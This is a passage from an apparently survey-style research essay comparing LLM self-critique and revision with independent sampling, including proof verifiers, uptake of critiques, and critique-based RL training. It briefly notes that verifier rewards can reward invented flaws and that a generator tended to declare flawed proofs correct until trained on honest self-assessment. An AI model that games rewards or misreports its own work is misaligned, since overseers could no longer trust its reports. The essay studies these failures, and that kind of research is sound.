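| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six settings, three rounds of self-critique didn't change accuracy at all. Corrections and new errors could have cancelled out, but with five exact ties, it's more likely that the model rarely changed its answers. Voting therefore won because it raised accuracy and self-critique didn't. Counting the tokens that the models read would widen the gap, since Self-Refine has the model reread its own critiques and solutions.

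These models were also poor at ranking solutions. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight solutions and compared its pick with the most common answer among them. On MATH-500, the 3B model's picks were correct 52.0% of the time, while the most common answer was correct 69.3% of the time. For the 7B model, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, too close to show which method was better. An untrained critic of this size does not improve on majority voting, whether it ranks solutions or guides revisions.

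Larger reasoning models show a similar pattern. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models. They compared up to eight independent solutions with a chain of eight, in which the model saw either its last solution or all earlier ones. Independent solutions did better on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

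On AIME, asking the model to find problems in its last answer before improving it worked less well than telling it to answer again. In programming, the two requests did about equally well. Even giving the model real errors from the public tests didn't close the gap with independent samples.

Gu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of exploration, since solutions in a chain resembled each other more than independent ones did. Better selection among the independent solutions didn't explain the gap, because it remained when a perfect selector chose from both sets. Long prompts didn't explain it either. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.2%, compared with 62.2% without it.

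The models also generated fewer thinking tokens when the prompt included earlier solutions, averaging under 2,000 when it kept up to eight. That weakens the comparison, because eight solutions in a chain then used fewer thinking tokens than eight independent ones. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing equal numbers of generated tokens. Independent samples still raised the share of problems with at least one right answer much more than the chain did. The chain also needed more computation per token, because the model had to process a longer context.

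Except where the feedback comes from test errors, these studies cover models that criticise or reconsider their own work. They are strong evidence against using extra tokens for this, but they provide little evidence about an accurate critic that has information the generator lacks.

### Why long proofs need a critic either way

Voting on the final answer takes the least compute of the ways to choose among sampled solutions, but it doesn't work for proofs. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have no lines in common, and there is no short answer to vote on. A critic has to read the proofs and rank them instead. A fair comparison between sampling and revision therefore uses the same critic for both, either to rank new proofs or to write reports that guide revision.

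Sampling whole proofs also takes many more attempts when the proofs are long. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and the generator gets each one right 80% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds only 1.2% of the time, so getting one correct proof would take about 87 attempts on average, or more than 1,700 lemmas. With an exact checker, the generator could keep each correct lemma and retry only the failures, which would take 25 lemmas on average. The checker would only need to mark each lemma as correct or incorrect, without explaining the errors.

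Three systems use revision. Huang and Yang send a bug report back to the model that wrote the proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train one model to both write and judge proofs. Aletheia, described by Feng and colleagues, has a separate generator, verifier and reviser, all built on Gemini.

| System | What the critic outputs | What triggers a revision | Closest comparison |
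|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | A verdict, a list of quoted passages with the issue in each, and a log that checks every step | Errors or gaps in the report | Best of 32 samples, at unmatched compute |
| Shao and colleagues | An analysis of the issues and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 | A self-assigned score below 1, or in the larger search, no proof that passes all 64 checks | Fewer rounds of revision |
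| Aletheia | A natural-language review that sorts solutions by how much work they need | A verdict that the solution needs minor fixes | Deep Think at similar compute |

None of these comparisons isolates what the critique says.

### A bug report at the Mathematical Olympiad

Huang and Yang's report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the proof is incomplete. An optional review deletes issues that aren't real. If the solver disagrees with a remaining issue, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly.

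With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring about 85.7%. The baseline came from MathArena, an independent evaluation project, where each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked one for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

This is a large gain, and sampling many solutions didn't achieve it. But the pipeline differs from sampling in much more than its use of a bug report. It has its own prompt that stresses rigour, and it gives the solver a second thinking budget to improve its draft before any verification. For Gemini that means up to 32,768 more tokens, and the researchers noticed clear improvements at this stage. The pipeline also checks a finished proof five times and reruns the whole procedure "some number of times", so its total compute is unknown.

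The baseline may also have picked badly among its 32 proofs and discarded a correct one. A cleaner test would give fresh proofs the same prompt and second thinking budget, then use the five-pass verifier to choose among them. Another would keep the revision loop but include only the verdict from each report. Without these controls, the score shows that the pipeline works but doesn't isolate the effect of the written report.

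All three models failed the sixth problem. Gemini's proof assumed that any tile must lie entirely on one side of a dividing line, but a tile can cross it. The pipeline never got the model past this kind of error, and the researchers suspect that the model still can't do some kinds of combinatorial reasoning.

### Training a verifier whose reasons are true

Shao and colleagues first trained their verifier to match experts' scores. If it predicted a score of $s'$ and the expert gave $s$, it earned

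$$1-|s'-s|,$$

provided that it also wrote an analysis in the right format. Like other rewards for correct verdicts, this one can also reward invented flaws. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate.

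That result would allow an unusually clean experiment. The two versions of the verifier score equally well, but one explains better. If a generator revised the same proofs with each version's analyses, any difference in the revisions would come from the explanations. The paper doesn't report this test, or one in which the generator sees only the score.

The generator also learned to review its own proofs. Without this training, it tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and honest, accurate self-assessment at 0.24, so admitting a flaw earned more reward than denying it. At test time, the generator revises until it gives its proof full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems, average proof quality rose substantially as the limit on attempts increased. The extra attempts used more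 compute, however, and the experiment didn't test using the same compute to generate fresh proofs.

For the hardest problems, the researchers combined sampling and revision:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that found issues.
3. The model writes one revised proof from each pair, and the new proofs join the pool.
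4. The process repeats up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

Each repetition produces 512 revised proofs. A full run produces 8,256 proofs per problem, and about 528,000 analyses if the revised proofs also get 64 each. This search solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Comparing these results with those from 8,256 proofs written from scratch and ranked by the same verifier would show how much revision contributed.

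Later systems use the same design. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts with 128 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 8,192 checks before any revision. It then refines the best 32 proofs for up to eight rounds, using eight analyses of each proof and preferring those with the lowest ratings.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes another Nemotron system and tests variations on this design, including other ranking rules, revisions based on several proofs at once, and sorting proofs early so that they could be treated differently. Some variations sped up the early search, but none improved the final results. Aggressive early sorting threw out proofs that later led to correct ones. This is modest evidence for revision, since a system that only ranks proofs would have discarded them too. But the variations changed which proofs the system revised and how, so they don't show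 what the critiques added.

### Aletheia and research mathematics

The evaluation of Aletheia comes closest to comparing revision with sampling at equal compute. Feng and colleagues ran its baseline, Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel, at many budgets with the same base model. Human experts graded both systems on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench. Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think at every budget, including budgets larger than Aletheia's. The match in compute is only approximate, because Aletheia sets its stopping point during the run.

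The researchers credit separating checking from writing. Their models found flaws more often when given a finished solution without the thinking that produced it. This may be because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of thought makes a wrong solution look better supported than it is. In either case, leaving out the thinking would help a verifier reach the right verdict, whether or not its explanation then helped the reviser. The comparison can't separate the effect of better verdicts from the effect of the explanations.

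Some of Aletheia's reliability comes from declining to answer. On doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Declining to answer helps mathematicians who have limited time for checking, but it relies on the verifier's verdict and requires no revision. The verifier is also fallible. InfoQ (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that Aletheia still makes more errors than human experts.

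Newer research agents make the choice between revising and sampling less clear. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes several of them in its survey of related work. Rethlas adds searches for theorems and counterexamples to its loop of drafts and referee reports, and can break a problem into smaller ones. Danus runs many workers in parallel and stores the claims that pass an independent review in a shared graph, so a failed attempt can still produce useful lemmas. RMA keeps a record of revisions and unresolved issues, and Ansatz also stores plans and counterexamples.

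Storing lemmas in this way could produce the large savings calculated above, but only if the reviews are accurate. Danus and Ansatz use language models to review lemmas, and a false lemma that passes could invalidate every proof that depends on it. OSVerify, which Liu describes, is meant to make reviews more reliable by having one agent flag possible errors and another confirm them. This should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch errors that the first agent misses.

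Formal proofs avoid the problem of unreliable reviews, because a compiler can check every step. *OProver* (2026) generates 32 proofs, then uses the compiler's messages to revise them over several rounds. When its developers removed the feedback, the 8B model's success rate fell from 91.8% to 87.7% on MiniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, and from 9.0% to 5.7% on the harder PutnamBench. They attribute most of the system's gains to feedback, but the version without feedback also stopped after the first round, so it had fewer attempts. The Goedel-Prover-V2 ablation is more informative, because it removed the feedback but kept the revisions.

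## Records of whether generators act on critiques

After a correct critique, a generator can still fail, either by repeating its old answer or by changing it to another wrong one. Jiang and colleagues' term "feedback resistance" covers both failures, and final accuracy doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, an evaluation has to record whether the critic flagged a real error, whether the next solution changed, and whether the change fixed the error.

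In the gain formula, the first stage is the catch rate $r$. The other two make up the repair rate $c$:

$$c = u \times s,$$

where $u$ is uptake, the share of correctly flagged solutions that change, and $s$ is the share of those changes that end in a right answer. If $c$ is 0.2, the generator may be changing every flagged answer and getting one in five right, or changing one in five and getting them all right. A better explanation might help the first generator. The second does well whenever it responds, so the first thing to look at is how the critique reaches it.

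### A precise reviewer whose critiques changed little

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages on 4,181 problems from a cleaned version of Omni-MATH. The open model gpt-oss-120b played every role and graded the submitted answers against the answer key. In the simplest setup, one agent answered once. In the second, one agent could submit up to three times and got a hint from the grader after each failure.

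The other two setups had the same three submissions but added internal review. In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor (the generator) writes the solution, and a reviewer (the critic) criticises it before submission. In the discussion, three peers work on a shared answer and submit it only when all approve.

| | One answer | One agent retrying | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
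| Right on first submission | 56.8% | 57.4% | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Right in the end | 56.8% | 78.8% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens generated per problem | 18,000 | 48,000 | 400,000 | 616,000 |
| Grader calls per problem | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.19 | 1.35 |

Collaboration added at most about two points on the two easiest of the ten difficulty levels, and roughly 10 to 20 points on levels 6 to 9. Compared with one agent retrying, the pipeline and the discussion each used about 5.5 million tokens per extra problem solved. The pipeline used as many tokens as eight runs of the retrying agent, and the discussion as many as almost 13, but the experiment didn't include a vote among that many runs.

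The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, since the answer was wrong 86.1% of the time when it raised a warning, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. But correct warnings changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion, and led to a repair 5.1% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 28.6% in the discussion. The table applies these rates to 1,000 warnings from each system.

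| Out of 1,000 warnings | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 861 | 644 |
| Correct warnings after which the next answer changed | 289 | 602 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 44 | 184 |
| False alarms | 139 | 356 |
| Right answers spoiled | 11 | 104 |
| Net gain in right answers | 33 | 80 |

In one recorded run, the reviewer wrote out a corrected final answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one. The same tendency to keep original answers protects correct ones. The pipeline kept 92% of the correct answers that its reviewer wrongly flagged, while the discussion kept only 71%.

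A second breakdown tracks every wrong first draft through the internal review. The pipeline kept the same wrong answer in 48.8% of cases, switched to another wrong answer in 40.2% and corrected the answer in 11.0%. In the discussion, the figures were 26.2%, 48.1% and 25.7%. Yang and colleagues describe the 48.8% as neglected critique, but this overstates the neglect because the figure covers all wrong drafts, and the reviewer failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong answers it saw.

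Uptake explains only part of the difference in repairs. Of the wrong drafts that changed, 21% became right in the pipeline and 35% in the discussion. If the pipeline had changed as many drafts as the discussion did, at its own success rate, it would have repaired about 16% of the wrong drafts, closing only a third of the gap. The rest of the gap comes from the discussion's higher success rate, perhaps because three peers had worked on the answer.

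The two designs differ in their prompts, their memory, the number of rounds, who sees the current answer and who must approve it, so the comparison can't show that low uptake caused the pipeline's lower accuracy. Some of the 93.5% comes from the approval rule, because peers who reject an answer can replace it themselves. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the result as a comparison of whole designs.

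A smaller replication used Gemma 3 27B in the acting roles on 835 problems. The pipeline had much lower uptake than the discussion (9.2% against 74.2%) but higher final accuracy (65.6% against 58.7%). One agent retrying without collaboration scored 60.5%, which was also higher than the discussion.

### Two attempts to raise uptake

Yang and colleagues also varied how the critique reached the executor, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. In one version, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's points. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake fell from 33.6% to either 17.5% or 20.0% (the paper gives both figures). The executor could follow the instruction in one sentence and then keep its answer. Jiang and colleagues also saw generators agree with feedback but ignore it.

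The other version placed the critique in the executor's working context, next to the current answer, instead of in a separate advice field. This raised accuracy to 86.3%. The paper presents the result as a partial success for more direct delivery, but that judgment depends on the baseline. Uptake was 22.7% or 24.7%, higher than with forced acknowledgement but lower than in the original pipeline. Correct critiques led to repairs 4.4% of the time, slightly less often than in the original.

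So accuracy rose while measured uptake fell. The researchers suggest that the new arrangement solved some problems before they entered the set on which uptake is measured. If so, the extra accuracy isn't evidence that the executor followed critiques more often.

Giving the original pipeline more rounds of internal review also produced 86.3% and used 557,000 tokens per problem. The extra rounds raised the share of falsely flagged answers that ended up wrong from 8.3% to 18.3%.

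### Repeated answers and empty changes

Newer models vary widely in how often they act on feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. On programming tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same program in 48% of its revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

A generator can change its answer and still ignore the feedback. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side hustles who was supposed to decline off-topic questions. It answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and received feedback that it should have declined. In later attempts it still answered the question, recommending live event painting, then pet portraits, then commissions. A measure that only compares answers would count each of these changes as uptake.

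Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check 842 revisions against the feedback that prompted them. It classified 22% as satisfying none of the feedback, 34% some and 44% all. Even revisions in the last group often failed, because they broke requirements that the previous attempt had met. This happened most often on tasks with many separate requirements and less often in programming.

Generators can also fail in the opposite way, by changing their answers too readily. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model was told that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. It abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

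Models may repeat an old answer partly because it is in the prompt. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) after one of their own tool calls had failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, even though the prompt then included the error message.

To find out why models repeated failed calls, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't show whether the call had worked. The failed call's own text accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying it. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

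Deleting the whole failed attempt increased exact repetition, because a model that always picks its most likely output gives the same output for the same prompt. This is consistent with the earlier result that Qwen3-8B fixed more answers when its old solution was hidden, because that prompt still included the fact that its answer was wrong. Both results support using a critique that describes the error without reproducing the whole faulty solution, though much larger models may copy less.

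Yen and colleagues also varied what the feedback contained. On specialist reasoning tasks graded with a rubric, they counted how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt. They pooled results from five models, with 30 tasks each.

| What the generator received | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Verdicts | 34.4% |
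| Critiques by a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Critiques by a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Written critiques did no better than resampling unless the critic had information that the generator lacked. This is strong evidence that fluent criticism isn't enough, but weaker evidence that explaining errors helps, because a critic with the rubric can give the generator a hint by telling it what the grader wants. In programming, where a model can often work out for itself why a program failed, verdicts alone raised Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts.

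### The same error as one's own or someone else's

Some models correct an error when it appears to come from another person but leave the same error alone in their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested this by inserting the same mistake into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but ended its turn without correcting it when the claim was in its own reply.

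Tsui measures the gap as

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}},$$

where each $A$ is the share of cases in which the model still reached the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to flawed solutions from PRM800K.

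The models were able to correct their own mistakes but did not use this ability. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and on two of the three test sets one distilled 70B model did slightly better with errors in its own reply. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake.

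Those figures come from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and attributed them to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because a model relies on the same false information in both cases. The test also changes more than authorship, because the model replies to the user's error in a new turn but has to interrupt its own output to correct itself.

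Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the turn structure less. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. The rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher in these conditions for 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

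Repetition alone doesn't explain this. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised explicit corrections by only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. A plain wrapper with no named source raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 16.7% to 40.0%, and labelling the claim as memory raised it to 70.0%.

But final answers barely improved. The models had often recomputed the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so the new label mainly made them report an error they were already working around. In a critique-and-revise loop, a critic that reads the solution as someone else's work may report more errors, but Chen and colleagues give little reason to expect more repairs from the relabelling itself.

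### Strict and gentle critics in theoretical physics

The tone of a critique might also affect whether a generator acts on it. Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?*, tested this with SCALAR, a system in which one model solves a problem, a second criticises the solution and a third scores it out of 100. The problems were three textbook exercises in quantum field theory and string theory. The critic saw the reference solution but was told not to reveal it.

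The critic followed one of five strategies: challenging claims aggressively (adversarial), flagging errors precisely (strict), asking guiding questions (pedagogical), making gentle suggestions and accepting partial progress (lenient), or critiquing without any instruction about style. Each of three generators completed 900 runs.

| Generator and critic | Effect of the critic's strategy |
|---|---|
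| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pedagogical, lenient and default feedback led to higher average scores than strict or adversarial |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B with DeepSeek-R1 70B | No reliable effect |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B with itself | No reliable effect |

Haiku's result is unlikely to be chance for average scores ($p = 0.0009$), but the strategies made no clear difference to how often it solved a problem ($p = 0.27$). Both DeepSeek generators did best with lenient feedback, but the margins were too small to trust. Harsh criticism was never reliably best. The strict critic, which came closest to naming errors exactly, had no advantage over one that asked questions. Telling the generator to act as an expert or a student also made no reliable difference.

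DeepSeek-R1 70B's average score rose from 67.3 on the first attempt to 80.7 at the end, and the 8B version gained about as much. Niarchos and colleagues attribute the gains to the dialogue, but they did not test generators that retried without critiques. The loop also stopped as soon as a solution passed, so even new attempts unrelated to the critiques would have raised the final average.

The researchers also plotted the average change in score after each turn against the score before it. On the hardest problem, both DeepSeek generators tended to improve from low scores and stopped improving at about 63. The 8B model stopped improving in a similar way on one of the easier problems, but the 70B model didn't.

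The same pattern would appear if the critiques had no effect and every revision were a fresh draw that scored 63 on average. Revisions of drafts below 63 would then usually score higher than the drafts, and revisions of drafts above 63 would usually score lower. A control without critiques would show whether this explains the pattern or whether critiques stop working at 63.

### User feedback at three levels of detail

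*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) comes closer to separating a verdict, an explanation and a hint. The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model damage each answer in four ways. The model reversed a cause and its effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one entity for another, or inverted a logical condition. A large generator, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the damaged answers. The table gives the percentage of faults they fixed.

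| Simulated user feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Each extra level of detail helped both generators. Saying what was wrong added 3.1 points over a verdict for the large one and 6.4 for the small one. Those comparisons used about 400 damaged answers per generator, so neither difference is conclusive alone, but they point the same way. For the small generator, the biggest step by far was from an explanation to a hint, at 15 points. It may often have understood the complaint without knowing what to write instead. (The paper also reports Qwen3-8B's first and last figures as 42.7% and 77.9%.)

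The faults were small insertions into good answers, so they are probably easier to repair than a generator's own mistaken reasoning. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the large generator and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less reliable because a model judged whether each revision resolved the complaint, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers).

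Model judges were worse still at comparing whole revisions. The researchers took damaged answers that a generator had fixed only with feedback, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the revision made with feedback or the one made without it was better. It chose the one that fixed the fault 80.9% of the time for the small generator, but only 54.6% for the large one. In the real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seems to be why the judge often chose them. An evaluation that relies on such preferences can record a successful repair as a failure, most likely when the generator couldn't have found the error without feedback.

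## Training generators on revised solutions

A generator trained on successful revisions may later solve similar problems in a single pass, without a critic. AutoMathCritique's self-training loop added successful revisions to its fine-tuning data. Newer methods use them in reinforcement learning, where they can supply the first correct answer to a problem that the generator always fails.

### When every attempt fails

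Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, has the generator write a group of solutions to each problem. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each solution relative to its group, using the same formula CTRL uses for critiques. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the answers are wrong, every score is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

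This happens most on hard problems. A generator with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. If a critique raises that chance to 30%, eight revisions will include at least one right answer 94% of the time.

A generator can also get a first success without a critique. *Learning from Failures* (2026) has the generator correct its own old attempts, and drawing more solutions may work too. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares critiques with resampling on tasks for AI agents, using eight second attempts in each condition. Late in training on WebShop, a simulated online shop, second attempts guided by a critic raised the average reward by 7.54, compared with 0.23 for fresh attempts.

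### Critiques for problems that GRPO couldn't solve

In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that after ordinary GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts on 29% of its 4,000 training problems. They then had three GRPO-trained generators revise their failed solutions after a bare verdict, a verdict with the right answer, or a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of failed problems for which at least one revision was right.

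| Generator | Share of problems failed | Verdict | Verdict and right answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 20.0 |

Generators scored far higher with critiques than with either a bare verdict or the right answer. The scores with the right answer were about as low as those with a bare verdict, which is strange because a generator could have solved every problem by copying the answer from its prompt. The generators must have failed to use most of these one-line messages. They may therefore have scored poorly with verdicts as much because they didn't use short feedback as because verdicts contain little information.

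The critiques also contained more than explanations, since GPT-4o saw the right answer. The paper's sample critique gives both the correct method and the final answer, 7/25. The benefit was also small in absolute terms for Qwen3-8B, the only generator already trained to reason at length. GPT-4o produced usable critiques for about half of Qwen3-8B's 600 failed solutions, and 32 of those critiques led to a right answer, compared with 20 of the 600 after bare verdicts.

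Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for critiques. Suppose a solution has $L$ steps, each with $S$ possible versions, and only one combination is right. If feedback covers only the final answer, the generator may have to search $S^L$ combinations. If the critic locates the first error each time, the generator can correct each step before moving to the next, which takes about $L \times S$ attempts. If the critic also supplies the correct step, the number falls to about $L$. With ten steps and five versions of each, the three totals are about 9.8 million, 50 and 10.

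Most of the saving in this argument comes from knowing where the error is, as in the earlier prefix calculation. The experiments didn't test feedback that gave only the error's location, so they can't show whether this holds in practice.

### What Critique-GRPO learns from a revision

If none of the generator's solutions to a problem is correct, Critique-GRPO has the generator revise them and adds a selected revision to the group of solutions, favouring correct revisions. (In the paper's pseudocode, the generator instead revises every solution, even correct ones.) The training objective treats the added revision as a response to the problem alone, so the generator learns to write it without a critique.

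The method also gives more weight to words in the revision to which the generator assigned a low probability. A word with a 10% probability gets about three times the weight of a nearly certain one. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, measured without critiques at test time.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
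| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Critique-GRPO with verdicts | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO with verdicts and right answers | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO with GPT-4o's critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Training with critiques added 2.5 points over training with verdicts for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 2.2 points for Qwen3-8B. This was less than half of the total gain over GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and about half for Qwen3-8B.

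An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B-Base breaks down the rest of the gain. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the original model raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.7%. Adding a randomly chosen critique-guided revision raised it to 43.3%, and preferring correct revisions raised it to 44.0%. Giving extra weight to unlikely words added the last 3.1 points. The ablation did not apply the same weighting to correct answers found by resampling, so it doesn't show how much of this last gain required critiques.

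A leaked answer doesn't seem necessary. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own critiques from a prompt without the right answer, it reached 68.1%, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques. More detailed critiques didn't help. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 46.0% with critiques of about 2,079 tokens and 47.1% with critiques of about 683 tokens.

### How MulFeRL assigns credit

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, also use critiques only for problems on which every attempt fails, but allow more than one round of feedback:

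1. The generator writes eight solutions. A program gives each one a reward of 1 if both the answer and the format are right.
2. If the group contains both right and wrong solutions, the system applies GRPO and moves to the next problem. If all eight are right, it skips the problem.
3. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o comments on them two at a time and merges its comments into one message. The message names the earliest mistake, quotes the faulty line, explains the errors and lists steps for fixing them. The prompt forbids it to reveal the final answer.
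4. The system inserts this message into a fixed slot at the start of the generator's reasoning. The generator then writes eight new solutions from scratch, without the old ones in its prompt.
5. If the new group is mixed, the system applies GRPO. If all eight are right, it trains on the contrast with the previous group. If all eight are wrong, it requests one more round of feedback, then gives up without changing the generator.

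The critic's feedback is not rewarded, and the generator is not trained to reproduce it. Feedback that sounds convincing but doesn't lead to a correct answer has no effect on training.

The contrast in line 5 is necessary because GRPO can't learn from a group whose answers are all right, just as it can't learn from one whose answers are all wrong. The system therefore pairs each new right solution $y^+$ with an old wrong one $y^-$ and minimises

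$$-\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[s(y^+) - s(y^-) - \gamma]\big).$$

$s(y)$ measures how much more likely the current generator is to write $y$, per token, than a fixed reference copy is. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tau$ sets the sensitivity, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin. Minimising the loss makes the right solution more likely relative to the wrong one.

This contrast matters only if feedback often turns eight failures into eight successes. If each new solution has a 50% chance of being right, all eight are right only 0.4% of the time, compared with 43% of the time if each has a 90% chance. Yet removing the contrast lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 2.4 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, so complete turnarounds can't have been very rare. Some messages apparently took the generator from near-certain failure to near-certain success. An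 explanation that removes a systematic error could do this, but so could a hint that reveals the method.

### How much of the gain needs explanations

On eight tests taken without feedback, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 46.3% after training with MulFeRL, 42.8% with Critique-GRPO and 39.6% with GRPO. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the averages were 68.4%, 63.7% and 61.2%. MulFeRL's output format doesn't explain its lead, because GRPO and Critique-GRPO did slightly worse when they used the same format.

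But MulFeRL can write up to 24 solutions to a problem, while the GRPO baseline writes eight. If each fresh solution had a 5% chance of being right, 16 more would include at least one correct one 56% of the time. The ablation that removes feedback also removes these extra attempts, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of more attempts.

Two other experiments in the paper allow a better comparison. In one, Li and colleagues trained versions of MulFeRL and Critique-GRPO with verdicts alone and let each revise once after a verdict at test time. In the other, they gave the same test-time feedback to the generators trained with full written feedback. The table combines these results, so only the training differs.

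| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no feedback | 41.4 | 62.7 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdicts | 43.0 | 63.7 |
| Critique-GRPO, written feedback | 43.2 | 63.9 |
| MulFeRL, verdicts | 43.1 | 64.4 |
| MulFeRL, written feedback | 47.3 | 69.1 |

For MulFeRL, training with verdicts added about 1.7 points over GRPO, and replacing the verdicts with written feedback added 4.3 and 4.7 more. Nearly three-quarters of its lead over GRPO therefore depended on the content of the feedback. For Critique-GRPO, written feedback added only 0.2 or 0.3 points, far less than the two or more points Zhang and colleagues found. Critique-GRPO adds only one revision to each group in this comparison, which may limit the feedback's effect, but the two papers' evaluations also differ in other ways.

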